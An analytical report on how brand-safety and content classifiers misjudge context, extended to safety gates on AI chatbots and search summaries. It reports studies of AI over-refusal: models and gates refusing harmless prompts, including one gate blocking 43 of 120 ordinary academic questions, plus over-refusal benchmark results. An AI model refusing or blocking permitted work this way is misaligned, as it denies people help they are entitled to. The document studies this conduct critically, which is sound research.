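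A publisher's total loss depends on both this price gap and the share of pages affected. Pragad told Digiday that a publisher with $100 million in revenue would lose $30 million from a 30% drop. That would be right if the tools flagged every page. Newsweek reports blocking of up to 50% of its ad space. If half its space sold at a 30% discount, it would lose about 15% of what it could have earned, which would still be enough to turn a profit into a loss at many news businesses.

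Some publishers report much heavier blocking than others. When CHEQ ran its list on 30 neutral or positive articles from two gay news sites, it blocked 73% of them. In Digiday's *Black-owned publishers say they still suffer from discriminatory keyword blocklists, miscategorized content*, executives at Black-owned publishers said that 15% to 37% of their traffic can be blocked at times. These are the companies' own counts, mostly for particular campaigns. Part of the problem came from rating whole sites instead of single pages. Group Black, which sells ads for a network of such publishers, said page-level ratings from DoubleVerify had opened up nearly 15% of its ad space.

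The measurements published in 2026 still don't give a reliable total. The newspaper group Hearst and Mobian, a company that sells an alternative to the established tools, found that "certain" providers had misclassified 38% of Hearst's newspaper impressions. A share of impressions is more useful than a count of pages because it reflects what people read, but Mobian was in effect assessing its competitors. Digiday's *Hearst rethinks brand safety to unlock news ad yield* gives no figure for lost revenue, but reports the two companies' estimate that correcting the ratings could lower ad prices by up to 27%, because advertisers would no longer compete for a small pool of approved pages. If so, some of the benefit would go to advertisers, and publishers would gain only if they sold enough extra ad space to make up for the lower prices.

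British publishers have recent evidence of blocking, but not of how much revenue they lose to it. In *Advertiser blocklists spread during pandemic and have only got worse*, Allan (2026) describes one advertiser's list of 34,000 words in 22 languages and says that keyword lists blocked 45% of Reach's coverage of the Euro 2024 final. Allan, who heads Newsworks, gives no estimate of lost revenue more recent than the £50 million forecast from 2020. Mantis, which had counted the blocked football articles, couldn't immediately say how much money Reach had lost on them.

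## Did machine learning make the tools more reliable?

Language classifiers should avoid the crudest mistakes of keyword lists. We don't yet know whether they are more accurate overall, because there is no public set of pages with agreed ratings to test them on. Outsiders can compare the tools' ratings with each other, and the tools often disagree.

The most detailed check comes from Smith and colleagues, who examined 4,352 news articles and found ratings by Oracle, DoubleVerify or Integral Ad Science on 3,219 of them. Of the rated articles, 43.99% were marked unsafe by at least one company. The share was 52.14% on general and breaking-news sites and 32.67% on sites with a narrower subject, such as business or technology. This gap is to be expected because general news sites cover more wars, crimes and disasters.

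Integral Ad Science flagged 54% of the articles it rated, DoubleVerify 36% and Oracle 22%. These rates aren't directly comparable because the companies mostly rated different sites. Only 672 articles had ratings from more than one company.

### Two or three ratings of one article

| Companies compared | Articles | Disagreement on "safe" or "unsafe" | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle and Integral Ad Science | 329 | 29.79% | 0.42 |
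| Oracle and DoubleVerify | 249 | 14.06% | 0.53 |
| Integral Ad Science and DoubleVerify | 94 | 37.23% | 0.19 |
| All three | 89 | 41.57% | 0.35 |

The 89 articles in the last row all come from Forbes and are also among the 94 in the row above. The companies disagreed on 22.98% of the 583 articles with exactly two ratings.

Most of the difference between 41.57% and 22.98% arises because the higher figure counts any disagreement among three tools. When three yes-or-no ratings are not unanimous, one differs from the other two, so two of the three pairs disagree. The average pair of tools therefore disagreed on 27.7% of the Forbes articles (41.57% × 2/3).

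Percentages can also make agreement look better than it is. If two tools each flagged a random 10% of articles, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) without analyzing a word. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this kind of luck:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. The usual recommendation is an alpha of at least 0.8, or at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

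None of the four comparisons reaches an alpha of 0.67. Integral Ad Science and DoubleVerify disagreed on 37.23% of the articles. Their alpha of 0.19 implies that shuffling their ratings at random would have produced disagreement on about 46% (37.23% ÷ 0.81), so their actual disagreement was only about a fifth lower than chance. Oracle and DoubleVerify disagreed much less often, but partly because both rated most articles safe.

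Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the companies' categories. Smith and colleagues counted any flag from Integral Ad Science as "unsafe", and that company has categories that Oracle lacks, such as politics, so the two could differ on an election story without either making a mistake. But the extra categories can't easily explain the 21 articles that Oracle rated unsafe and Integral Ad Science rated safe.

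### Disagreement within a category

Comparing ratings for the same subject avoids most of this problem. Smith and colleagues matched categories only when their meanings were clearly similar. They did not pair Integral Ad Science's "Drugs" with DoubleVerify's "Drug Abuse", for example. They counted two companies as agreeing if both flagged an article in a category, even if one called the risk low and the other high.

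Most articles have nothing to do with any given category, so the researchers calculated percentages only for cases where at least one company had raised a flag. The companies disagreed in 231 of these 369 cases, or 62.60%. Some of the results were:

| Category | Companies compared | Disagreements | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Oracle, Integral Ad Science | 27 of 31 | 0.19 |
| Violence | Integral Ad Science, DoubleVerify | 19 of 26 | 0.31 |
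| Crime | Oracle, Integral Ad Science | 37 of 61 | 0.50 |
| Death or injury | Oracle, DoubleVerify | 24 of 42 | 0.56 |
| Terrorism | Oracle, DoubleVerify | 5 of 12 | 0.73 |

Leaving out the articles that everyone cleared makes the percentages look high. Alpha includes those articles, and it was still below 0.67 in 17 of the 19 comparisons. The two exceptions were terrorism, shown above, and the comparison of Integral Ad Science and DoubleVerify on crime, which was based on only seven flagged articles.

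The hate speech result may largely reflect a difference in strictness. Oracle flagged only nine articles for hate speech in the whole sample, so Integral Ad Science alone must have flagged at least 22 of the 27 disputed articles. But neither company was consistently stricter across all the categories they share. Oracle alone raised 75 flags, and Integral Ad Science alone raised 66, including 39 for low risk, which an advertiser could choose to accept.

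Integral Ad Science's ratings also conflict with each other. The company has separate "Adult" and "Sexual Content" categories, and of 179 articles flagged in at least one, 155 were not flagged in the other. Of those 155, 36 were flagged as medium or high risk, and 12 of the 36 discussed sexual assault, sex trafficking or rape. The company's two drug categories disagreed on 44 of 46 articles. The two ratings in each pair are in separate data fields and may come from separate classifiers, but an advertiser that excluded only one category could miss many pages that the other would catch.

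### From disagreement to error

When two tools give different answers to the same yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. Smith and colleagues usually couldn't tell which, because they had no human-checked ratings to compare with. They did read some of the articles, and found clear mistakes by all three companies:

- Integral Ad Science rated an article about a Samsung phone update as high risk for drugs.
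- It also rated an article about plans for an Arizona highway as medium risk for adult content.
- Oracle labeled a New Yorker article about Black identity as unsafe and related to crime.
- DoubleVerify put no "death and injury" flag on a report of exploding Hezbollah pagers that cited 9 deaths and 2,750 injuries.

The researchers found nothing in the phone article to explain its rating. With a keyword list, a publisher can usually find the word that caused a block. A classifier may make fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes will be harder for a publisher to predict or dispute.

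These examples don't give an error rate. The researchers couldn't tell from browser data which ratings led to blocks, and other publishers' articles may differ. One researcher works at DeepSee.io, a company that studies the quality of publishers' sites, and may have a commercial interest in the subject.

The study also can't show whether the tools have improved. In Adalytics' 2020 sample from The Wall Street Journal, two tools disagreed on 41.3% of articles, more than any pair in the newer study, but the two samples cover different sites and mostly different tools. The pager explosions happened in September 2024, which was also the last month Oracle supported its product, so the newer ratings probably date from around then. Classifiers built on the language models of 2026 may do considerably better.

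### Hateful pages with clean ratings

Edited news sites publish few pages that are unfit for every advertiser, so they are a poor place to look for under-blocking. In August 2024, Adalytics looked at other sites after a multinational brand asked it to review the brand's ad placements. The brand's agency, buying platform and verification company had all already said its campaigns were 100% brand safe.

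Adalytics' *“AI” brand safety technology* documents ads from hundreds of major brands on racist, violent or sexually explicit pages. Most of the examples come from Fandom, a large site that hosts user-written wikis. The title of one page called for the lynching of Black people, and another page repeated a racial slur 5,861 times. Both fall below the industry's "floor", the minimum standard for carrying any advertising. The offensive words were in the pages' addresses, so even a crude keyword list should have caught them.

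Code in some of the ads suggested that the buyers had paid for protection. IKEA ads on the lynching page contained a reference to a charge for DoubleVerify's brand-safety service. A Grammarly ad on the page with the repeated slur contained a similar reference to Integral Ad Science.

The ratings are more direct evidence. Integral Ad Science's ratings appear in a page's code, unlike DoubleVerify's, according to AdExchanger's *Adalytics Report Challenges Verifiers And Pubs That Claim 100% Brand-Safe Media*. Integral Ad Science rated one page with a racial slur and a sexual term in its title "very low" risk in all seven categories that Adalytics could see, apparently including hate speech and offensive language. It rated at least one explicit page as high risk for adult content, but it gave the same rating to a CNN story about a space capsule. It also gave an article about pumpkin spice lattes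 a medium rating for alcohol. In 10 of the 12 months to March 2024, The Washington Post's homepage had a medium rating for violence at least once.

Both companies disputed the findings, in DoubleVerify's *Upholding Accuracy* (2024) and Integral Ad Science's *An Update for Customers and Partners Following a Recent Adalytics Report*. They made two of the same objections:

- Adalytics couldn't see the advertisers' settings. An advertiser may have chosen to monitor unsafe pages without blocking them, or may have put a publisher such as Fandom on a list of approved sites.
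- Adalytics had confused code from the companies' services for publishers with code from their services for advertisers. Outside sources disagreed, telling Digiday that the report accurately reflected both kinds, according to Digiday's *New Adalytics report raises new questions about use of AI systems*.

An ad on a hateful page doesn't by itself show that the page was misclassified, because the advertiser's settings may have allowed the ad. But those settings don't affect the page's own rating, so they can't explain why its risk was rated "very low". Integral Ad Science replied that the examples covered only one part of its products. DoubleVerify said it had accurately classified all the content shared with it, but outsiders can't check this without seeing its ratings. The evidence of misclassification is therefore much stronger for Integral Ad Science.

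DoubleVerify also complained that the researcher had "arbitrarily searched for racist terms", so the results didn't show the scale of the problem. This is largely fair, since Adalytics used pages that were easy to find and says it can't estimate how common such placements are. Searching for bad pages is a sensible way to find out whether a tool misses any, but it can't measure the tool's overall miss rate.

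In its defense, Fandom told Digiday that the examples came from old wikis with very little traffic, and that less than 0.08% of its content had been flagged as inappropriate. That percentage counts only flagged content. Fandom said its moderation systems had not flagged the pages in the examples, so the figure doesn't measure how many similar pages they missed.

AdExchanger reported that both verification companies advertised 100% suitable placements, a claim that a single bad page disproves, however rare such pages are. Rocky Moss, chief executive of DeepSee.io, said in Digiday's *AI Briefing* that any such classifier should be expected to produce some false positives and false negatives, and that selling one without saying so is dishonest. Neither company directly answered Digiday's questions about how its models judge a page and whether it checks pages in real time or only occasionally.

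A worse case followed in February 2025, when Adalytics reported ads beside pornography, and possibly child sexual abuse material, on the image-hosting site imgBB, according to DoubleVerify's *Statement on Adalytics Report* (2025). Digiday reported that two US senators wrote to the chief executives of both verification companies, among others. DoubleVerify then widened its monitoring, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Expands Content Monitoring After Report Cites Tech*.

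### Reddit's human reviewers

Human review doesn't obviously solve the problem. Reddit said in 2022 that each new forum, or "subreddit", stays closed to ads until it passes a "manual human review". Marketing Brew's *Reddit’s advertising policy seems to differ from subreddit to subreddit* (2022) examined labels that appeared to show the results. Forums about ska music and giving up smoking were closed to ads, while one about alcohol was fully open. Some of the harmless forums may have been closed only because nobody had reviewed them yet.

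Chris Vargo, an advertising professor who had co-founded a contextual advertising company, collected the labels for Marketing Brew. In a 2024 study that Smith and colleagues discuss, Vargo and two co-authors compared Reddit's labels with scores from Perspective, an Alphabet tool that detects abusive language. They scored about 2.8 million posts from March to June 2022. Reddit had closed 66 of the 100 subreddits with the highest scores for attacks on people's identity, and 56 of the 100 most profane. (The study's abstract wrongly presents similar percentages as the share open to ads.)

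Reddit's reviewers probably missed fewer of the worst forums than the third to a half that the study's results suggest. The study counted forums labeled "some ads" as open to ads, although Reddit told Marketing Brew that most advertisers used its standard selection, which seems to exclude those forums. Two of the researchers also checked 2,000 posts that Perspective had flagged and found that up to 30% of the flags were wrong, depending on the type of abuse.

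Vargo and co-authors suspect that Reddit was lenient with large forums because they bring in more advertising revenue. Their evidence is weak. Forums with more subscribers were only slightly more likely to be open to ads (a correlation of 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A forum's number of posts, which should also affect how many ads it can show, did not correlate with its label.

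### Both errors in one tool

The same tool can both over-block and under-block. The evidence is clearest for Integral Ad Science, which rated a story about a space capsule as high risk for adult content and a page titled with a racial slur as very low risk for everything. Smith and colleagues describe fewer individual mistakes by the other two companies, a false alarm by Oracle and a miss by DoubleVerify. Forrester's *The Brand Safety Industry Is [Redacted]* makes a similar complaint about verification companies in general. Their technology marked an article featuring Taylor Swift unsafe because it contained the word "feminism", but let ads run beside content that Forrester considered too disturbing to describe.

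Advertisers can't fix these mistakes by changing their settings. The page with the slur has the lowest rating in every category, so it passes even the strictest setting. The space capsule story has the highest rating for adult content, so it passes only if the advertiser accepts all adult content. To run ads beside the story but not the page with the slur, an advertiser would need better ratings or its own lists of approved and forbidden sites.

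## Why do classifiers misread context?

Some mistakes by brand-safety tools have no visible explanation, such as the "high risk" drug rating given to an article about a phone update. Many others are context errors, in which the classifier misjudges what words mean or how they are used where they appear. A better language model can correct some of these errors, but it can't supply information the classifier never receives.

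### Words with several meanings

"Shot" can refer to a killing or to a scene in a film. Phil Andraos of Reuters told AdExchanger that many keyword tools block any web address containing "fire", which would include everything Reuters publishes about the band Arcade Fire. Smith and colleagues give the example of an article on breast cancer research that a tool marks unsafe because of the word "breast".

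The word "breast" also causes trouble for the moderation services that websites and app developers use to screen text. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost in Moderation* that it was among the five words that contributed most to false positives from Microsoft's service on one test set. Chatbots can make the same kind of mistake when they decide whether to answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program but looks like a question about killing a snake.

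Unlike a keyword list, a language classifier uses the whole sentence, but it may still give too much weight to a word that appeared mostly in harmful training examples. Researchers call this lexical overfitting.

In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on four of Meta's Llama models. They identified the words that triggered refusals of harmless prompts, then tried telling the model to ignore those words, shifting its attention away from them, and rewording the prompt. The models then answered substantially more of the harmless prompts and still resisted unsafe ones, which suggests that particular words, rather than the requests themselves, had caused many of the refusals.

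### Old lists and new events

Handwritten rules in an AI gate could go out of date, like advertisers' blocks on "Paris", which lasted from the Notre-Dame fire to the Olympics. For example, if a chemical plant exploded in a town called Milford, a search company might stop AI summaries for every query containing the town's name. If nobody removed the rule, people looking up Milford's school holidays two years later would still get no summary. A block on election questions, such as Google's, could also outlast its purpose.

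Lists also miss new words. Hartmann and colleagues sorted a sample of the moderation services' misses by cause. Depending on the service, 8% to 15% involved a disguised or unfamiliar name for the targeted group.

Sudden news causes a related problem for trained classifiers, because their training data ends before the event. In another invented example, a manufacturer recalls a baby formula. The brand's name appears in the gate's training data only in shopping questions, so the gate allows a summary even though the few pages about the recall contradict each other.

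People often respond to a new danger by blocking broadly, as advertisers did when they added "coronavirus" to their blocklists. AI companies may do the same. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might get more false positives while the company refined its classifiers to respond to new threats.

Novelty doesn't explain every mistake about an unusual event. DoubleVerify's classifier failed to flag the report of exploding pagers even though the text gave the numbers of dead and injured, which should have been enough information.

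### Reporting a harm and promoting it

Forrester lists "protest" among the terms that have caused articles to lose advertising without the brands' knowledge. A keyword tool can't distinguish a news report about a protest from a call to join a riot. Some advertisers would avoid both, so blocking the report isn't always a mistake. The distinction matters more for a category such as hate speech, because an article about a trial may quote the defendant's racist messages without being hate speech itself.

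Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes "vaccines are dangerous" uses the phrase to make a claim, while someone who criticizes a neighbor for saying so only mentions it. The caller in Rota's complaint who asked whether vaccines cause autism was mentioning a false claim to check it. Microsoft hasn't explained exactly why its filter blocked the question, but confusing use with mention is a plausible cause.

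Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, measured this confusion by pairing hateful or false texts with replies that disputed them, often by repeating some of their words. OpenAI's GPT-4 labeled 8.9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. Perspective, the Alphabet tool used in the Reddit study, flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech as toxic.

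The researchers also asked GPT-4 whether each reply used the harmful words or only mentioned them. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it misclassified on this question, compared with 4.5% of those it classified correctly. This suggests that confusing use with mention causes false positives, although some replies may be harder to judge in every respect. Explaining the distinction in the model's instructions reduced the errors.

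### Words for groups of people

Smith and colleagues describe Bishop's 2021 study of a tool that rated social media influencers for advertisers. The tool calculated a "family friendly" score from a list of keywords that included "gay" and "queer", which systematically disadvantaged LGBTQ creators. CHEQ's keyword test on two gay news sites showed a similar effect.

A trained classifier can develop this bias even if nobody puts the words on a list. Hateful posts often name the group they attack, so a collection of hate speech contains many such names. Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the sentences with certain neutral words for minorities in HateXplain, a widely used research collection, were labeled as hate speech. If a classifier flagged all of those sentences, 85% of its flags would be correct. If only 2% of the messages containing such words were hateful where the classifier was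 later used (an invented figure), 98% of its flags on those messages would be wrong.

In 2018, Dixon and colleagues published a large set of artificial sentences for testing how classifiers respond to words for different groups of people. Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers can also be biased by dialect, and are more likely to judge a text offensive if it has features of African American English.

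Commercial services still had the problem in 2024, when Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to Perspective and to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In one experiment, they replaced a word for a minority with the matching word for the majority and compared the two sentences' hate scores. Words for LGBTQ people raised the score in every service, and "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for Latino people, however, usually got lower scores than the matching words for white people. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

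Only the group word changed, which is strong evidence that it caused the difference. The effect on actual decisions can be large. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 test statements about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

The researchers also examined a sample of 928 false positives by hand. Depending on the service, between 6% and 27% were neutral statements that the service seemed to flag only because they named a group. Another 9% to 35% were plain descriptions, and 6% to 9% were replies opposing hate.

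Newer classifiers built to screen chatbot conversations also flag some groups more than others. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three of these "guardrail" models on sentences from the web. The table gives the share of sentences flagged, by the group mentioned:

| Guardrail | Transgender people | Cisgender people | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
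| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% |

The rates are high partly because every sentence had already set off at least one of four older filters. The sentences also differ in ways other than the group they mention. If more of the sentences about women came from sex advertisements, for example, even an unbiased guardrail would flag them more often. The word-swapping experiment avoids this problem.

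Two student annotators would have kept 91.3% of the text that the guardrails flagged in a sample of 500 sentences. This doesn't show how many of the flags were mistakes, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students were deciding whether to remove text from a model's training data. Someone could sensibly keep a sentence for training but not want a chatbot to say it to a customer.

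### Judging the wrong thing

Brand-safety tools that use only a page's address, or give a whole site a single rating, don't assess the content of the specific page where the ad would run.

A gate on a search query has a similar problem. It classifies a few typed words, but the right decision may depend on the person's purpose or on the answer the feature would give. In chat, it may also depend on earlier messages. Suppose a student has been discussing chess with a chatbot for an hour and asks, "What's the fastest way to kill his queen?" A gate that checks only the latest message could easily misclassify this as a threat. Yuan and colleagues built one of their test sets from multi-turn conversations to study this kind of situation.

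Hartmann and colleagues' results suggest that short texts are harder to judge. The table compares errors on Civil Comments, whose texts average 48 words, with errors on HateXplain, whose posts are shorter. Both test sets were balanced between hateful and harmless texts.

| Service | Civil Comments: false positives | Civil Comments: misses | HateXplain: false positives | HateXplain: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
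| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

Every service wrongly flagged a larger share of the short posts than of the longer ones. Length probably explains only part of this, because the two collections also differ in language and in how people labeled them. OpenAI's and Microsoft's services also missed less of the hate in the short posts, so they were more likely to flag short posts whether or not they were hateful.

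The unit of text being judged also matters when a company chooses a classifier. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven common safety tests, some of which use a user's prompt, some a prompt with its reply, and others a dialogue or a single statement. A good score on prompt-and-reply pairs is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work well in a gate that receives only the prompt.

### Tests with harmless prompts

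In 2024, Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts written by hand to resemble unsafe ones. They identified lexical overfitting, or oversensitivity to particular words, as a main cause of needless refusals. In 2025, Cui and colleagues published OR-Bench, a set of 80,000 harmless prompts that look toxic, in 10 categories. Both measure over-refusal, in which the model itself declines a harmless request, but researchers also use XSTest to test separate classifiers.

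Some recent classifiers do well on XSTest. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents one that reasons before it decides and wrongly flags only 4.8% of the test's safe prompts, or about 12 out of 250. The classifier was trained on a different collection of prompts, so it had not simply learned XSTest's style.

Hu's broader comparison gives more varied results. It used about 200 items from each of the seven tests, roughly half of them harmful, and asked every model whether to flag each item. These are some of the averages:

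| Model | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.5% | 20.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |

OLMo had a low rate of false positives, but it also let through more than half of the harmful items, so the low rate doesn't show that it is good at interpreting context. GPT-5.4 mini had almost the same rate of false positives and missed far fewer harmful items. Classifiers built for safety tended to produce fewer false positives than general-purpose models, but several missed more harm of kinds they weren't designed to detect.

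Tests with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items can't show how a classifier would behave on ordinary traffic, where most items are harmless. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) includes a test on randomly chosen posts, of which human annotators flagged 2.4%. Google's Gemini 3.5 flagged fewer than 6%, but Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, flagged 28.1% with one set of examples in its instructions and 55.1% with another. Even if Gemma caught every post the annotators flagged, only about 8.5% of its flags would have been right with the first set of examples (2.4 ÷ 28.1) and 4.4% with the second.

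### Words, intentions and instructions

A single "safe or unsafe" score can also hide why a model flagged something. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) separated three questions:

- Is the language itself explicit, severe or repeatedly offensive?
- Does the author intend or endorse harm?
- Does the text contain practical instructions for causing harm?

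A text can express a harmful intention without containing instructions, as in "I want to hurt him", or contain instructions without openly endorsing harm, as a fraud manual may. The researchers asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models to apply one question at a time to texts from four collections.

The models flagged mild or casual swearing, such as in a complaint about a bad film, although their instructions told them to allow it. They also often missed hostility expressed in polite language. In the Civil Comments dataset, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the texts with offensive language but only 33% of those with harmful intent. Zhang and colleagues note that flagging too much could keep ads away from harmless pages.

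The models also had trouble keeping the questions apart. The researchers selected messages from real chatbot conversations where the questions about intent and instructions should have had different answers. GPT-5.2 got both answers right for 17% of these messages, and Gemini for 7%. Llama 3.1 70B, the larger open model, wrongly labeled a message asking which piracy sites to avoid as containing instructions for harm.

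These figures depend on how the researchers defined the correct answers. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, such as neutrality and practical detail, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. In a check on 200 texts, the majority view of five people matched the labels for 82% of texts on offensive language, 84% on intent and 98% on instructions. Some of the models' apparent mistakes on offensive language and intent may therefore be errors in the labels, but label errors are unlikely to explain such large gaps.

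### A broad block can look like a misreading

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a June 2026 test by seconds0, found that the gate on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model blocked 43 of 120 ordinary academic questions. Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, answered all 120. The gate blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 on virology. It blocked none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics.

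The tester concluded that the classifier couldn't distinguish basic biology from risky research. But Anthropic says it intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. If so, the gate correctly classified the giraffe question as biology, and the false positive came from Anthropic's decision to block nearly the whole subject. That decision doesn't obviously explain why the gate also blocked the nine chemistry questions, so some of the blocks may still have been context errors.

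The test was small, and Anthropic can change the gate at any time without changing the model. Still, the test shows why over-refusal scores can't replace a test of the gate. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, but a low rate doesn't help if a gate blocks the question before it reaches the model.

### What better models can fix

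Mistakes about word sense should become rarer as models improve. Hu compared Llama 3.1 8B with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version given further training in step-by-step reasoning. With that training, false positives fell from 84.8% to 16.5%, while misses rose from 7.7% to 20.8%. Part of the change is that the model flagged fewer items overall, but its accuracy also rose from 54% to 82%, so it was better at separating harmful items from harmless ones.

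Better models should also confuse reporting with promoting less often, at least when the text makes the author's attitude clear. Bias against words that name groups may be more persistent, because a more capable model can still learn a misleading pattern from its training data. Developers can add harmless examples that mention those groups, then repeat the word-swapping test to see whether the bias is gone.

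Errors caused by old blocklists and sudden news are partly maintenance problems. A good classifier can recognize an Olympics story without help, but it can't override a rule that blocks "Paris" before the classifier runs. It also can't recognize that a product became dangerous this morning unless someone gives it today's news.

Missing information about purpose is harder to fix. Suppose 1,000 people search for "how much paracetamol is dangerous", and 20 of them are planning to harm themselves. The designers want to block the summary only for those 20, but a gate that receives only the typed words must treat all 1,000 people the same way. It can block the summary and be wrong 980 times, or let it run and be wrong 20 times.

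If p is the share of identical queries that the gate should block, its error rate is 1 − p when it blocks them all and p when it lets them all run. The lowest possible error rate is therefore the smaller of p and 1 − p, however good the classifier is. People face the same limit. Hartmann and colleagues' coders marked 9% to 17% of false positives as "unsure", depending on the service, in some cases because they needed more context to decide whether the text was hateful.

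This limit matters less in advertising, because a tool with the full text of an article can usually judge its subject. The advertising record may therefore make context errors look easier to fix than they will be for gates on short queries. A gate on the draft answer avoids part of the problem because it can assess what the user would read. For the paracetamol question, it could check whether the answer includes safe limits and where to get urgent help, without having to infer why the person asked.

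Another option is to give the gate more information about the user, but models don't always use it well. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more harmless requests when the prompt described a criminal-law setting, even when it invoked legal authority. The paper also cites a cybersecurity study in which telling a model that the user had authorization increased refusals. The extra words may have acted as further signs of danger. A gate that accepted such statements without checking them would let some harmful requests through, since anyone can claim to be a judge.

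## How do the gates on AI features in use today behave?

Much of the public evidence about working gates comes from Google's AI Overviews, because anyone can type a search and see whether one appears. Outsiders can't see why an Overview is missing, though, and Google publishes only general rules, without thresholds or a list of blocked subjects.

### Google's rules

Google says that it tries to keep Overviews off highly sensitive subjects and searches with few reliable sources, and that it shows them only when it has high confidence in the answer. Google's March 2025 guide to the feature adds that an Overview should offer something beyond the ordinary results and may not appear for breaking news, where accuracy depends on the latest information.

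The rule about added benefit makes it hard to tell why an Overview is missing. Someone who types "facebook login" wants a link, and a summary would only get in the way. From outside, its absence looks just like a safety block, even though nobody has judged the subject unfit or the answer unreliable.

Health isn't on Google's list of subjects to avoid. For searches that could affect someone's health or finances, which Google calls "Your Money or Your Life" queries, Google promises in the guide to hold sources to a higher standard and, in many cases, to advise people to consult an expert. Google therefore intends Overviews to appear for many medical searches.

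AI Mode, Google's separate AI search, answers far more queries than Overviews do. Under Google's rules, it should still show links instead of an answer when Google's systems detect that someone may be at risk of self-harm or is looking for explicit material. It should generally do the same when confidence in the answer is low, which Google says is more likely for current events. Google wrote these rules when AI Mode was an early experiment, and expected it to answer more questions as it improved.

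### 55,393 trending searches

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, tested the gate over 40 days in March and April 2026. Each day they collected the searches that Google Trends listed as popular or rising in the US, in 19 categories, and entered them in a fresh browser with no search history. Of the 55,393 searches they ran, 7,583 (13.7%) returned an Overview.

| Type of search | Searches | Share with an Overview |
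|---|---|---|
| Questions | 4,198 | 64.7% |
| Everything else | 51,195 | 9.5% |
| Hobbies and leisure | 1,185 | 46.1% |
| Science | 1,560 | 39.9% |
| Health | 278 | 26.6% |
| Sports | 28,446 | 9.8% |
| Politics | 2,166 | 7.5% |
| Climate | 1,735 | 7.4% |
| Beauty and fashion | 142 | 3.5% |

Sports made up half the sample, and Google can show a live score without an AI summary, so the 13.7% isn't the rate for all Google searches.

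How often an Overview appeared varied widely with the wording of the search. Searches that began with "how" got one 84.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those that began with "who". The rate was 3.4% for two-word searches and 58.1% for those of six words or more. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found the same tendency in people's browsing records from March 2025, so it isn't limited to trending searches.

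The gate was also fairly stable. When a search came up again on a later day, the outcome was the same 95.9% of the time. Much of that agreement is expected by chance, because only 13.7% of searches get an Overview and two unrelated decisions would therefore match 76% of the time. The observed agreement is well above that, even though the text of the Overviews and the pages they cited nearly always changed between days. This hints that the decision depends more on the query than on the details of each draft, although drafts with different wording may have been equally good.

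### Does Google hold back on politics?

Xu and colleagues describe the rates for politically sensitive topics as markedly lower and suggest that Google is exercising undisclosed editorial discretion.

The low rate alone doesn't establish this. Climate had almost the same rate as politics, and weather forecasts were a large part of that category. Beauty and fashion, a low-risk subject, had an even lower rate, but that comparison is weak because the sample was much smaller than climate's. Five Overviews in 142 searches are compatible with a true rate from about 1.5% to 8%.

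Wording may explain much of the gap. The share of questions can't explain all of it, because even searches that weren't questions got an Overview 9.5% of the time, but search length could. If 55% of the political searches were two words long, such as a politician's name, and the rest were three-word phrases, the average rates for those lengths would give about 7.5% (0.55 × 3.4% + 0.45 × 12.6%) without any rule about politics. This split is hypothetical, because Xu and colleagues report the rates by subject and by wording separately. They have released their data, so someone could compare political searches with others of the same form and length.

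Comparing nearly identical searches gives better evidence of special treatment. Gülen (2025), in *Google AI blocks Trump dementia query summaries*, reported that the search "does trump show signs of dementia" produced a message that no Overview was available, and that AI Mode didn't write an answer either. Google did provide summaries for similar searches about Joe Biden and Barack Obama, a difference that wording can't easily explain. But a few searches aren't enough to tell whether Google had a rule about Trump, a rule about the health of a sitting president, or less confidence in the sources it found that day.

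### Are Overviews better where they appear more often?

Xu and colleagues also split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to check them against the cited pages. They found 11.0% of the claims were unsupported or conflicted with a source. The true share may be as low as about 5%, because the researchers couldn't check the social media and video pages that some Overviews cited.

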